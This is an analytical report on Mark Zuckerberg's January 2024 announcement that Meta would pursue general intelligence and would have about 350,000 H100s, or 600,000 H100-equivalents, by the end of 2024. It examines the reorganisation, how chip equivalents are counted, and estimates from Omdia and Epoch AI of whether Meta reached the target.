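# Zuckerberg's January 2024 goal of general intelligence and 600,000 H100-equivalents

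## What Zuckerberg announced on 18 January 2024

On 18 January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, posted a short video on Instagram. He said that the company's long-term goal was to build "general intelligence", open source it responsibly and make it available to everyone. He forecast that by the end of the year Meta would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s including its other chips.

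General intelligence was a new aim for Meta's product teams. Kahn (2024) wrote in Fortune on the day of the announcement, in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent against Google*, that they had mostly wanted AI for particular jobs, such as tagging friends in photos, recommending posts and weeding out fake accounts. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until 2022, had dismissed talk of human-like general AI as "technobabble". Zuckerberg described the change more mildly to investors soon afterwards. He said that Meta's researchers had worked on general intelligence for more than a decade, and that it would now be "the theme of our product work as well" (Constellation Research, *Meta's Zuckerberg lays out AI vision with heavy dose of open source*).

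### Chips, models and research groups

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. This suits the arithmetic of neural networks, so AI companies buy GPUs in large numbers to train models and run them for users. The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the company's leading AI chip in 2023 and early 2024. A company with different kinds of chips can give a single total in H100-equivalents, counting each chip by its computing speed relative to one H100.

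That total covers Meta's whole fleet, meaning all of its AI chips. A training run uses only a cluster, a group of chips wired together for the job. Meta's clusters were much smaller than its fleet. In an engineering post that March, Meta (2024) described two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each, built to the design it was using to train its next language model.

That model was Llama 3, part of Meta's Llama family of large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code. Meta let outsiders download the trained parameters, or weights, of Llama 2, the current version in January 2024, and run the model on their own machines. Meta calls such releases open source, but "open weights" is more exact because the download leaves out the training data and other things a programmer would need to rebuild the model.

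Two groups at Meta did most of this work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) laboratory, which Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg is the latest billionaire who wants to create artificial general* dates to 2013. Meta set up the other group, GenAI, in February 2023 under Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president who reported to Chris Cox, the head of products, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). GenAI's task was to get generative AI, which produces text and images, into Meta's apps quickly.

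### The video, in order

Zuckerberg began by saying that he was bringing these two groups "closer together" to support the long-term goals of building general intelligence, open sourcing it and making it useful in daily life. The Hill's *Zuckerberg says Meta training next generation of AI models* quotes the phrase from the video.

Zuckerberg justified the goal by the products Meta wanted to build. He said the next generation of services, including AI assistants and AIs for creators and businesses, "requires building full general intelligence". The best of these would need progress in every area of AI, including reasoning, planning, coding and memory. His argument calls for breadth because an assistant with only some of these abilities will fail at tasks that need the others. He told investors much the same. The argument does not require the assistant to match a person at each task, and Zuckerberg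 did not say in the video how good it would have to be.

Zuckerberg then said the technology was so important that Meta should open source it and make it available as widely "as we responsibly can", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Meta is building a superintelligent AI*.

Zuckerberg then said Meta was building an "absolutely massive" infrastructure. By the end of the year, it would have "around 350,000 NVIDIA H100s", or around 600,000 H100 equivalents "if you include other GPUs", according to McKay's transcription in *Zuckerberg Outlines Meta's Grand AI Ambitions, Massive Infrastructure Investments*. Zuckerberg added that Llama 3 was already in training.

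Zuckerberg ended the video by discussing glasses, which Meta already sold with cameras under the Ray-Ban brand. He said that people would need new devices for AI, and that many would talk to an AI throughout the day through glasses, which let it see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears. He expected this "over time" in the video, and by the end of the decade in the written post quoted in Silicon Republic's *Meta focuses research efforts on ‘general intelligence’ AI* (2024). He gave no date for general intelligence.

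### "General intelligence" and AGI

Zuckerberg used the phrase "general intelligence" in both the video and the captions. Reporters mostly wrote "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, instead. VentureBeat, a technology news site, opened its story by saying that Meta was developing open source AGI, and Engadget put the term in its headline. Tom's Guide wrote of a "superintelligent" AI, which usually means one that surpasses people.

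Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "artificial general intelligence" or a test for it. They adopted the term in the 2010s, according to Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024), to distinguish the broad aim of human-level thinking from narrow feats such as beating a master at the board game Go. Kahn's definition, a single system that can perform most of the cognitive tasks a person can, is as good as any. When Alex Heath of the technology site The Verge asked Zuckerberg what he meant, he said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" and that what mattered to him was the range of abilities.

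The press did have grounds for the connection, since senior people at Meta were using the stronger terms. Heath's *Inside Meta’s big AI reorg* quotes an internal note in which Cox told employees that Llama would become "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI". On the day of the video, LeCun wrote that future assistants would need "human-level intelligence", though VentureBeat pointed out that he had often doubted that AGI would come within five years. Zuckerberg's own statement was looser, and it would be a mistake to hold him to a definition because he had declined to give one.

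### The versions of the forecast

Zuckerberg gave the forecast in a video, a caption on Instagram and a post on Threads, Meta's text-based network. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reproduced the caption. Zuckerberg also gave figures to Heath in an interview that The Verge published the same day. Paul's story *Meta ramps up AI efforts by building chip arsenal, consolidating teams*, which Reuters distributed, drew on the two posts. Meta put the forecast in writing again in March.

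| Version | H100s by the end of 2024 | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Video (McKay) | "around 350,000" | "around 600,000 H100 equivalents" |
| Instagram caption (TechPowerUp) | "350k" | "almost 600k" equivalents |
| Threads post, partly paraphrased (Silicon Republic) | roughly 350,000 | roughly 600,000 equivalents |
| Interview with Heath for The Verge | more than 340,000 | almost 600,000 GPUs |
| Reuters (Paul) | about 350,000 | about 600,000 "total GPUs" |
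| Engineering post, March 2024 (Meta) | 350,000 | nearly 600,000 equivalents |

The small differences in the H100 column hardly matter, because "more than 340,000" and "around 350,000" are compatible and both are round projections for eleven months later. "Almost" and "nearly" 600,000 suggest that the planned total was slightly below 600,000.

The change in the last column is more serious. Zuckerberg's own posts gave the total in H100-equivalents, but Heath and Paul both wrote of 600,000 GPUs, turning a measure of computing power into a count of chips. If most of Meta's other GPUs were older and slower than the H100, Meta would have needed well over 250,000 of them to supply the remaining 250,000 equivalents, bringing the total above 600,000 chips. Paul also attributed the remainder to "other suppliers". Zuckerberg had said only "other GPUs", and Heath, in his account of the interview, named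 the A100, an earlier Nvidia chip.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to buy 350K Nvidia GPUs to build artificial general intelligence* (2024) wrongly described the 350,000 H100s as chips that Meta was about to buy. Zuckerberg was forecasting how many Meta would have at the end of the year, including any it already had. He did not say how many that was, as CNBC noted in a story that Newsio reposted. Industry analysts cited by The Verge estimated that Meta received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and at least three times as many as any other customer. On that estimate, Meta would need about 200,000 more in 2024 to meet the forecast. McKay's article put the cost at about $9 billion and TechPowerUp's put it at $10.5 billion, but both figures cover all 350,000 chips, so neither shows how much Meta still had to spend.

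Zuckerberg told Heath that Meta's capacity might be larger than that of any other single company. Paul compared it with a system Amazon was building with 100,000 of its own Trainium2 chips and one Oracle had brought online with 32,000 H100s. These comparisons exaggerate Meta's relative size because they set single systems against an entire fleet. Google's capacity is harder to measure because it relied mostly on chips of its own design, so a count of Nvidia's deliveries leaves out most of its computing power.

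### The reorganisation and the recruits

Kahn judged Llama 2 to be among the most powerful open models but not quite as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Zuckerberg conceded to Heath that Meta was behind, and said he wanted it to reach the state of the art with Llama 3 and its successors and eventually to lead the industry.

The reorganisation was meant to help, but it was smaller than many headlines implied. Kahn described a merger, and PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring* described a consolidation into "a single group", but according to Heath, the change was to reporting lines. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the vice president who ran FAIR, had reported to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer and head of Reality Labs, which makes Meta's headsets and glasses. They would now report to Cox, who already oversaw GenAI. Meta had placed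 LeCun's research team inside Reality Labs in 2022, according to The Verge's *Meta head of ai jerome pesenti to depart in reorg*, and the new arrangement reversed that move.

Zuckerberg told Heath that Bosworth had suggested the change so that the two executives would not have to work out every question of coordination between them. FAIR had already run fairly independently, and he did not expect the new arrangement to "feel that different". Kahn's comparison with Alphabet, which had merged Google Brain and DeepMind the year before, therefore goes too far. But Cox's note points to a real shift in priorities, since in it he tied research to the company's products and made Llama the main outlet for that research.

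Zuckerberg told Heath that the focus on general intelligence was "important to convey" because many of the best researchers wanted to work on the more ambitious problems. Kahn thought recruitment was a large part of the announcement's purpose. Google was reportedly giving some AI engineers stock worth seven figures to keep them from leaving for OpenAI, and Meta, whose executives had mocked AGI, was at a disadvantage in recruiting people who hoped to build it. Kahn also inferred that the chip figures were meant to attract researchers, who wanted access to scarce GPUs. Unlike Google and Microsoft, Meta had no cloud customers to share its H100s with. The recruiting motive helps to explain why Zuckerberg declared the goal before he could define it, though it does not make the goal insincere.

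Companies kept competing for AI researchers after the announcement. In April, Fortune (2024) listed several who had just left Meta, including Devi Parikh, a senior director of generative AI. It also cited a report in The Information that Zuckerberg was writing personal emails to Google DeepMind staff to recruit them.

The announcement also raised doubts about Meta's commitment to the metaverse, the shared virtual world for which Zuckerberg had renamed the company in 2021. Reality Labs had lost more than $37 billion between late 2020 and the autumn of 2023, according to a CNBC tally cited by Silicon Republic, and FAIR was now leaving the division. Zuckerberg denied that Meta was pivoting away from the metaverse. He told Heath that the company was still spending more than $15 billion a year on it, and that much AI work would stay within Reality Labs. In his written post he called AI and the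 metaverse "connected", with the glasses as the link. Meta's spending as of early 2024 supports his denial, although he now talked about AI first.

The announcement combined a forecast, a goal and a promise, each of which has to be checked differently. The forecast had a number and a date, so a reliable count of Meta's chips at the end of December 2024 could settle it, at least for the H100s. The figure of 600,000 also depends on a conversion that Zuckerberg did not explain. The goal of general intelligence had no deadline or definition, so whether Meta pursued or abandoned it has to be judged from what the company went on to build and how it later described its aims. Zuckerberg promised to open source the result "responsibly", and because he controls Meta through his voting shares, he would decide whether that condition was met. Releasing the weights of Llama 3 would be consistent with the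 promise without fulfilling it, because the promise was about a system that did not yet exist. For the same reason, a later decision to keep a stronger model closed would not automatically break it.

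## What the figure of 600,000 H100-equivalents counted

Meta never published the rule it used to convert its other chips into H100-equivalents. The usual one is:

H100-equivalents = sum, over all chip types, of (number of chips × speed of one chip ÷ speed of one H100)

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, defines the unit in its *FAQ* by a chip's speed, meaning the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second, according to its specifications. Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, so a chip can store each number in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32 and do more calculations in the same time. For chips that cannot work in 8 bits, Epoch uses the 16-bit speed. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

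NVIDIA gives a figure twice as high, 3,958 trillion, and lists 1,979 trillion as the 16-bit speed. Both figures assume "sparsity", a feature that doubles a chip's speed when enough of a network's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* notes that the values halve without it. The ordinary ("dense") 8-bit speed is therefore 1,979 trillion. Comparing one chip's dense speed with another's sparse speed gives a result that is off by a factor of two.

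### The other 250,000

The 350,000 H100s count as 350,000 equivalents, which leaves 250,000 for Meta's other GPUs. Heath had named the A100. NVIDIA (2021) rated it at 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The H100's rate is 1,979 trillion, so one A100 is worth about 0.315 of an H100. Meta would have needed about 793,000 A100s to supply the remaining 250,000 equivalents with A100s alone.

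AMD, Nvidia's rival, rates its newer MI300X chip at 2,614.9 trillion operations per second, or 1.32 H100s, so about 189,000 of them could have supplied the remainder. The whole fleet would then have held about 539,000 chips, compared with 1.14 million if the remainder were all A100s. The reporters who turned 600,000 equivalents into 600,000 GPUs could therefore have overstated or understated the number of chips.

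It is hard to believe that A100s made up the remaining 250,000 H100-equivalents. The largest group of A100s Meta had described was a research cluster of 16,000, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. The Next Platform (2024), a site that covers data-centre hardware, guessed that Meta had 76,000 A100s and 62,000 older V100s, which it counted as 23,700 and 3,875 H100s. Together these make up only 11% of the 250,000. The site called this "a thought experiment", and it did not encounter the shortfall because, like SiliconANGLE, it assumed all 350,000 H100s were new purchases and so arrived at a total of 500,000.

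After counting the older chips, Zuckerberg's figures still leave about 222,000 equivalents unaccounted for, and faster chips probably made up most of that gap. In the week of the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* (2024) suggested two possibilities, AMD's MI300 series, which the research firm SemiAnalysis said Meta was buying in large numbers, and Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. Filling the gap would take about 168,000 MI300Xs or about 88,000 Blackwell chips of the type that Epoch counts as 2.53 H100s each.

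Epoch later estimated that Meta's AMD chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to 220,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 152,000 to 320,000. That is close to the 250,000 equivalents left after subtracting 350,000 H100s from the total, but the match is partly luck, because Epoch also estimates that Meta had far more Nvidia computing power than 350,000 H100s and some old A100s would provide. Still, AMD's chips probably made up a large part of the remainder and A100s a small part. Meta did not publish the actual mix.

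### Other ways of counting

The total also depends on the measure used. For example, a hypothetical Meta fleet of 350,000 H100s, 100,000 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each and 165,000 MI300Xs would come to almost exactly 600,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed.

| Measure | Total for the invented fleet |
|---|---|
| 8-bit speed for every chip | 600,000 |
| 16-bit speed for every chip | 600,000 |
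| 8-bit speed, but 16-bit for the A100s | 584,000 |
| 8-bit speed, with 100,000 of Meta's own MTIA chips added | 617,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 672,000 |
| Memory capacity | 846,000 |

Measuring every chip at 16 bits instead of 8 doesn't change the total, because all three run at half the speed and the ratios stay the same. The total changes only if the precisions are mixed, with the H100 measured at 8 bits and the A100 at 16. One reason to mix them is that the H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the kind used in training, while the A100 handles only integers at that precision. NVIDIA mixes them when it describes the H100's main arithmetic units as up to six times faster than the A100's. Mixing halves the value of an A100, to 0.16 H100-equivalents. The invented fleet loses only 16,000 equivalents because it has few A100s, but a fleet that used A100s for the whole remainder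 would fall from 600,000 to 475,000.

Memory matters because a model has to fit on the chips that run it, and because a chip serving users often spends more time reading numbers from memory than multiplying them. The MI300X has 192 gigabytes to the H100's 80, so it counts as 2.4 H100s by capacity and about 1.6 by bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. An 80-gigabyte A100 equals an H100 in capacity but has a third of its computing speed. Counting memory would make a fleet of such chips look larger, but Meta's phrase "equivalents of compute" suggests that it counted computing speed.

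MTIA, the chip Meta designed for itself, would add little to the total. Meta rates the second generation at 354 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, about 0.18 of an H100. StorageReview's *Meta Unveils Next-Gen Meta Training and Inference Accelerator MTIA* lists the first generation at 102.4 trillion, about 0.05 of an H100. Even 100,000 of the newer chips would add only 18,000 H100-equivalents. Zuckerberg's figure probably excluded MTIA, because he referred to "other GPUs" and MTIA is not a GPU. Epoch also omits it from Meta's total because Meta had relatively few.

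### A fleet is not a training cluster

A training run can use only part of a fleet. Its chips work in step and constantly exchange results over a fast network, so one slow GPU holds up the rest. Chips in distant data centres count towards the fleet but are of little use to the run.

According to Meta, its first clusters linked about 4,000 GPUs and trained ranking and recommendation models, usually with 128 GPUs per job. When its engineers began to train large language models in 2022, they had to raise the number per job to 2,000 and then 4,000 within weeks. They then designed a cluster to use all the electricity available in one data-centre building, and in late 2023 built the two that Meta described in March 2024. Each had 24,576 H100s, but Meta gave them different kinds of network to learn which would suit larger clusters.

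Those two clusters contained 49,152 H100s, about 8% of the 600,000 equivalents that Zuckerberg forecast. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1 405B, on about 16,000 H100s, less than 3% of the forecast total. Even so, Epoch ranks that training run among the largest known at the time, with about twice the computation of GPT-4.

Meta later emptied five working data centres in a matter of months to build a much bigger cluster of 129,000 H100s, more than a fifth of the 600,000. Epoch describes a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built in late 2024 for its frontier models (those meant to compete with the best available). This may be the same cluster at an earlier stage. Even so, the largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s. It was for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model Meta never released.

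### Reels and the rest of the fleet

Meta used most of the other chips to choose and rank what people saw on Facebook and Instagram, and it had begun buying GPUs in bulk for that purpose. Facebook's feed originally ranked posts from a person's friends and the pages they followed, but Reels, Meta's short-video competitor to TikTok, recommends videos from strangers. Zuckerberg has said that this change raised the number of items the system might show someone from thousands to hundreds of millions.

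Sorting through so many videos takes a lot of arithmetic. Meta's system turns each video into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar videos. A model then uses the sequence of a person's clicks to predict which videos they will want next. Meta needed so many GPUs because it has to make these predictions separately for every user.

Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024) that the company had "under-built" its GPU clusters for Reels. He had then decided to build enough capacity for Reels and for another AI service of the same size, in case one emerged. He called the decision "somewhat controversial" and said it brought many questions about capital spending.

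In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg how he had known to buy H100s before the boom in generative AI. Zuckerberg replied that the decision "came from being behind" and that a shortage of GPUs had slowed Meta's attempt to catch up with TikTok. He had ordered enough GPUs for Reels and the feeds, and then doubled the order. He had expected the next big use to involve training large models, but "probably" for recommending content.

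This account is more believable than one in which he foresaw the importance of language models, partly because it is less flattering to him. It also means that some of the computing power he announced alongside the goal of general intelligence came from orders he had placed for other reasons.

When Patel brought up the 350,000 H100s, Zuckerberg answered, "That's the whole fleet." He said much of it trained models for Reels and the two feeds. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, was also "a huge thing," he said, because Meta served so many people. He thought Meta probably needed more inference for each unit of training than most companies developing such models did.

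Meta used MTIA to run the models that rank and recommend advertisements. Zuckerberg said that moving such inference onto Meta's own chips let it keep the more expensive Nvidia GPUs for training. MTIA thus left more computing power for Meta's language models, whether or not it counted towards the 600,000.

Recommendation models used 50% of Meta's GPU infrastructure, according to supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood's notes on talks that Meta's Balaji gave at the SC'24 supercomputing conference in November 2024. If the same share applied to the forecast of 600,000 H100-equivalents, at most 300,000 would be left for everything else Meta did with GPUs.

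### How much went to frontier AI

Epoch has estimated the frontier share separately. It estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and subtracts the chips that Meta had probably not yet installed, which leaves 562,000 in operation. Epoch assumes that 45% of these were used for frontier AI or basic research, and arrives at 248,000 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 124,000 to 480,000. The estimate covers inference as well as research and training, so it includes chips that ran Meta's chatbot for users.

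The 45% share for frontier AI is the weakest step in the estimate. Epoch AI had little evidence for 2024 and allowed for anything from 25% to about 80%. The lower limit is based on the cluster of 100,000 H100s, which was already more than a tenth of the fleet on any reasonable count. Balaji's figure is consistent with the central estimate, since 45% of the fleet's capacity could have gone to frontier AI if half went to recommendations, but he did not say what the other half was for.

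Epoch made the same kind of estimate for Meta's main competitors:

| Developer | Frontier AI computing power, end of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 |
| Meta | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 |
| xAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. OpenAI's figure is firmer than Meta's because OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its computing used, whereas Meta has never published how it divides its chips. But the table weakens the impression left by Zuckerberg's remark to Heath that Meta might have more capacity than any other company. OpenAI rented its chips and had no social network to run on them. On Epoch's central estimates, OpenAI had about 50% more computing power for frontier AI than Meta, though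 its total was smaller than the one Zuckerberg announced.

The figure of 600,000 was therefore an upper limit on the computing power Meta put towards general intelligence. If Epoch's central estimate is right, Meta was using about two-fifths of it for frontier AI at the end of the year, and a smaller share to develop new models. The total still mattered because a company can reassign chips it owns, and Meta had shown with the five data centres that it would displace other work to train a model. Zuckerberg also told investors that the training clusters were growing faster than the rest of the infrastructure.

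Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Meta's frontier computing power at 996,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, four times the figure a year earlier. Most of the increase came from a larger fleet, since Epoch raised its estimate of the frontier share only from 45% to 52%.

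## Whether Meta reached the target by the end of 2024

To meet the forecast, Meta had to have about 350,000 H100s on 31 December 2024, and its whole fleet had to have computing power equal to about 600,000 H100s. Zuckerberg rounded both numbers and put "around" in front of them, so a shortfall of two or three per cent would hardly count as a miss.

The meaning of "have" is less clear. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else. An estimate based on sales therefore includes some chips that have not yet reached their owner. The owner then needs weeks or months to install them. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has put its own installation time at about three months. Even after installation, some chips are out of use at times. Meta wrote in June 2024 that it takes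 small groups of servers out of service in rotation to upgrade them.

Meta thus owned fewer chips than had been shipped to it, and was running fewer than it owned. Ownership is the fairest test because Zuckerberg said how much computing power Meta would have and did not say that all of it would be running.

### Meta's statements

In March 2024 Meta (2024) repeated both numbers on its engineering blog. It was "aiming" to reach them by the end of the year, so the post is evidence only of the plan. The wording also helps with a later dispute, because Meta wrote of infrastructure that "will include" 350,000 H100s as part of a larger portfolio, which describes a total rather than a purchase.

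Three months later, in the post about upgrading servers, Meta mentioned "a plan to scale to 600,000 GPUs in the next year". The unit had changed from H100-equivalents to chips, and the deadline had moved from December 2024 to about the middle of 2025. The sentence was also about Meta's training infrastructure, whereas Zuckerberg had counted the whole fleet. The engineers were most likely repeating a familiar number loosely, as reporters had in January, but the plan may have slipped by six months.

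In July Zuckerberg appeared on stage with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference. Huang, who was in a position to know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Meta, mentioned 600,000, and Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg Tout Their Vision for AI* described Meta as "installing about 600,000 Nvidia GPUs". That count would exclude AMD's chips, and it is far more than Meta is likely to have received from Nvidia by then. A Voronoi chart using Epoch's estimates puts Meta at about 400,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024. Huang was probably repeating Meta's own target.

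On the third-quarter earnings call at the end of October, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. Meta therefore had at least 100,000 H100s running, but that minimum is less than a third of the 350,000 target.

Meta came closer to a confirmation at the SC'24 conference in November. In his notes on Balaji's talks there, Lockwood writes in the present tense that Meta has 350,000 H100s and 600,000 equivalents. Taken literally, this means that Meta reached both numbers more than a month early. Both are the same round numbers as in the January forecast, though, and an actual count in November would probably have been less round. The notes make it somewhat more likely that Meta reached the target, but Balaji may have been restating the plan.

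Meta's capital spending for 2024 was $39.23 billion, according to the fourth-quarter results it published in January 2025. That was more than the $30 billion to $37 billion it had told investors to expect at the start of the year, so budget cuts would not explain a missed target. The total covers buildings and networks as well as chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost between $20,000 and $40,000 in 2023 and 2024. At those prices, the 200,000 that Meta still needed would have cost $4 billion to $8 billion, or 10% to 20% of its capital spending. Meta could clearly afford them, but its accounts do not show how many Nvidia delivered.

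A few days before those results, Zuckerberg had forecast that Meta would have more than 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025. He gave no starting figure and was now counting GPUs instead of H100-equivalents, so nobody can use the forecast to calculate the size of Meta's fleet in December 2024.

In August 2025 Wes Bland, a research scientist at Meta, told the Hot Interconnects conference that the fleet "now exceeds" 600,000 H100-equivalents, according to Converge Digest. His statement doesn't show when Meta passed that number. Bland was more likely using an old number as a minimum than describing a fleet that had only just passed 600,000. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024, and a fleet growing at that rate would not still have been near 600,000 in August unless it had started the year well short. Read with the June 2024 post, which gave a plan for the middle of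 2025, the statement could still suggest that Meta missed the target. Bland also mentioned MTIA separately, as a supplement to the GPUs, which supports the view that the 600,000 never included it.

Epoch AI found that Meta did not confirm whether it had met the goal. The argument that it did therefore relies mostly on outsiders' estimates of what Meta bought.

### Adding up Omdia's estimates

The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta received 150,000 H100s in 2023. In December 2024 it estimated that Meta had bought about 224,000 Hopper chips that year, compared with 485,000 for Microsoft, the largest buyer (Fortune, 2024). The two Meta estimates total about 374,000, or 24,000 more than Zuckerberg had forecast.

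Omdia also estimated that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips in 2024, according to heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*. That made Meta AMD's largest customer. AMD supplied 43% of the GPUs shipped to Meta that year, according to *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, a forum post that reproduces a report from The Register. If all 173,000 chips were MI300Xs, worth 1.32 H100s each, they would add 229,000 H100-equivalents.

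| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100s received in 2023 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Hopper chips bought in 2024 | 224,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI300s bought in 2024 | 173,000 | 229,000 |
| Total from Omdia's estimates | 547,000 | 603,000 |
| A100s and V100s, as guessed by The Next Platform | 138,000 | 28,000 |
| Total with older chips | 685,000 | 631,000 |

Omdia's estimates thus come within 1% of Zuckerberg's total without counting older chips, which probably add little. Zuckerberg conceded to Huang that Meta had been "a little slow" in getting to GPUs, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Mark Zuckerberg Discusses AI Innovations*.

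The match is closer than the quality of the data would suggest. Omdia's analysts presumably knew about the public forecast, and if they used it to adjust their figures, the agreement is partly circular.

Epoch AI thinks Omdia's 2024 figures may be too low for Nvidia and too high for AMD. Omdia's total for Nvidia's sales is well below Epoch's, possibly because it covered only part of the year, in which case Meta may have bought more than 224,000 Hopper chips. Omdia's AMD figures give Meta and Microsoft about 80% of all the MI300Xs sold. Epoch thinks this is a lot for two buyers and treats the estimate as a high one, so Meta may have bought fewer than 173,000. With the older chips included, about 150,000 MI300Xs would still have been enough to bring the fleet to 600,000.

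The margin on the H100s is thinner, at 24,000. If Omdia overestimated 2023 deliveries by more than that, Meta fell short. The 224,000 chips delivered in 2024 may also include some H200s, a later Hopper chip with more memory than the H100 but the same peak computing speed, so counting them doesn't change the total in H100-equivalents. They don't count toward "350,000 H100s" if the phrase is taken literally, however, and Omdia does not break out their number.

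Blackwell chips, which Tom's Hardware had suggested might supply the remainder, can't have added much. Epoch AI estimates that Hoppers made up 95% of the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024, and Nvidia did not sell Blackwells in significant numbers until the last quarter. If Meta had been counting on Blackwells in January, it would have had to buy more of something else, and Epoch raises the possibility that it bought more Hoppers than planned.

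### Bought during the year, or owned at the end of it

Omdia's figures support the forecast only if 350,000 was the total Meta would own. Epoch AI instead writes that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers during 2024, and ITPro reported in March that Meta would acquire 350,000 H100s to expand its portfolio. Heath, who had interviewed Zuckerberg for The Verge, wrote that Meta would own 340,000 by the end of the year, and Tom's Hardware also took the figure as a year-end total.

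The difference is large. The table is based on the assumption that Meta had 150,000 H100s at the start of 2024 and on Epoch's estimate that Nvidia sold 2.7 million Hoppers that year.

| | Meta would own 350,000 by the end of 2024 | Meta would buy 340,000 during 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| H100s to buy in 2024 | 200,000 | 340,000 |
| Share of Nvidia's Hopper sales | 7% | 13% |
| H100s at the end of the year | 350,000 | 490,000 |
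| Omdia's 224,000, compared with the number needed | 24,000 more | 116,000 fewer |
| Equivalents left for other chips, out of 600,000 | 250,000 | 110,000 |

In his video, Zuckerberg forecast what Meta would have, not what it would buy, and Meta's wording in March fits that too. Epoch's reading of this as a forecast of purchases looks like the same mistake SiliconANGLE had made. On that reading, Omdia's figures would mean that Meta bought only two-thirds of what he forecast.

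The total of 600,000 equivalents is the same either way, and the two readings differ only in how much of it would be H100s.

### Epoch's estimate of the fleet

Epoch AI first estimates Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue. Bloomberg analysts put it at 9.3% in figures running to January 2025, and Epoch says Omdia's chip counts imply about 8.4%. Epoch settled on 9.5% after taking into account an earlier, slightly higher Bloomberg figure. That is about 11% of Nvidia's sales to data centres, because some of its revenue comes from gaming chips and other products that Meta has little use for. Epoch then assumes Meta received the same share of the AI chips Nvidia sold outside China, and adds 3% to 6% because the largest customers pay less for each chip.

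Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Meta owned Nvidia chips equivalent to 603,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 448,000 to 804,000. Including AMD's chips raises the total to 829,000, with an interval from 658,000 to 1.05 million, so even the bottom of that range is above Zuckerberg's target of 600,000. A note in Epoch's document gives the figure as "over 700k", which doesn't quite agree with the main estimate but is also above the target.

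Epoch's estimate is much higher than the sum of Omdia's, and most of the difference is in Nvidia chips. Eleven per cent of 2.7 million Hoppers is about 300,000, or less if the 2.7 million includes the slower chips Nvidia made for China. Adding the 150,000 from 2023 gives around 450,000 Hoppers, well above 350,000. Older chips, a few early Blackwells and a higher estimate for 2023 would have to account for the rest of the 603,000.

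The two estimates share some evidence, so they should not be treated as independent confirmation. Epoch took Meta's share of AMD's sales from Omdia, and also used Omdia's figures in estimating Meta's share of Nvidia's sales. Epoch's main addition is Nvidia's published revenue, which limits how many chips Nvidia can have sold in total. Epoch also estimated that Meta's spending on Nvidia products equaled about 30% of its 2024 capital spending, which Epoch found plausible because a growing share of Meta's budget was going to AI.

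Epoch AI used a simpler version of the method for its mid-2024 estimate. It took Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the ten quarters to July 2024, $111 billion, and subtracted the part from networking equipment. It then divided the remaining $90 billion or so by the price of a chip, treating everything sold in 2022 as A100s and everything sold later as H100s. This gave the equivalent of about 3 million H100s for all of Nvidia's customers, and about 400,000 for Meta. The estimate left out AMD's chips. If it is roughly right, Meta had two-thirds of its target in Nvidia chips alone halfway through the year, and the 173,000 MI300s would have more than covered the rest.

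Another estimate from late 2024 can't be used to check Meta's figure of 600,000, because it assumes that figure is accurate and uses it to calculate that Microsoft had the equivalent of 750,000 to 900,000 H100s.

Counting only running chips brings Epoch AI's central estimate below the target, to 562,000 H100-equivalents, a shortfall of 6%. The 90% interval runs from 368,000 to 778,000. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about one quarter between buying chips and using them, with a range from half a quarter to two quarters.

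### The verdict

Meta probably had 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. The probability is about 80% if H200s count, since Omdia's estimates put Meta slightly above 350,000 and Epoch's put it well above. If H200s don't count, the probability is closer to 65%, because subtracting a modest number of them would eliminate Omdia's margin.

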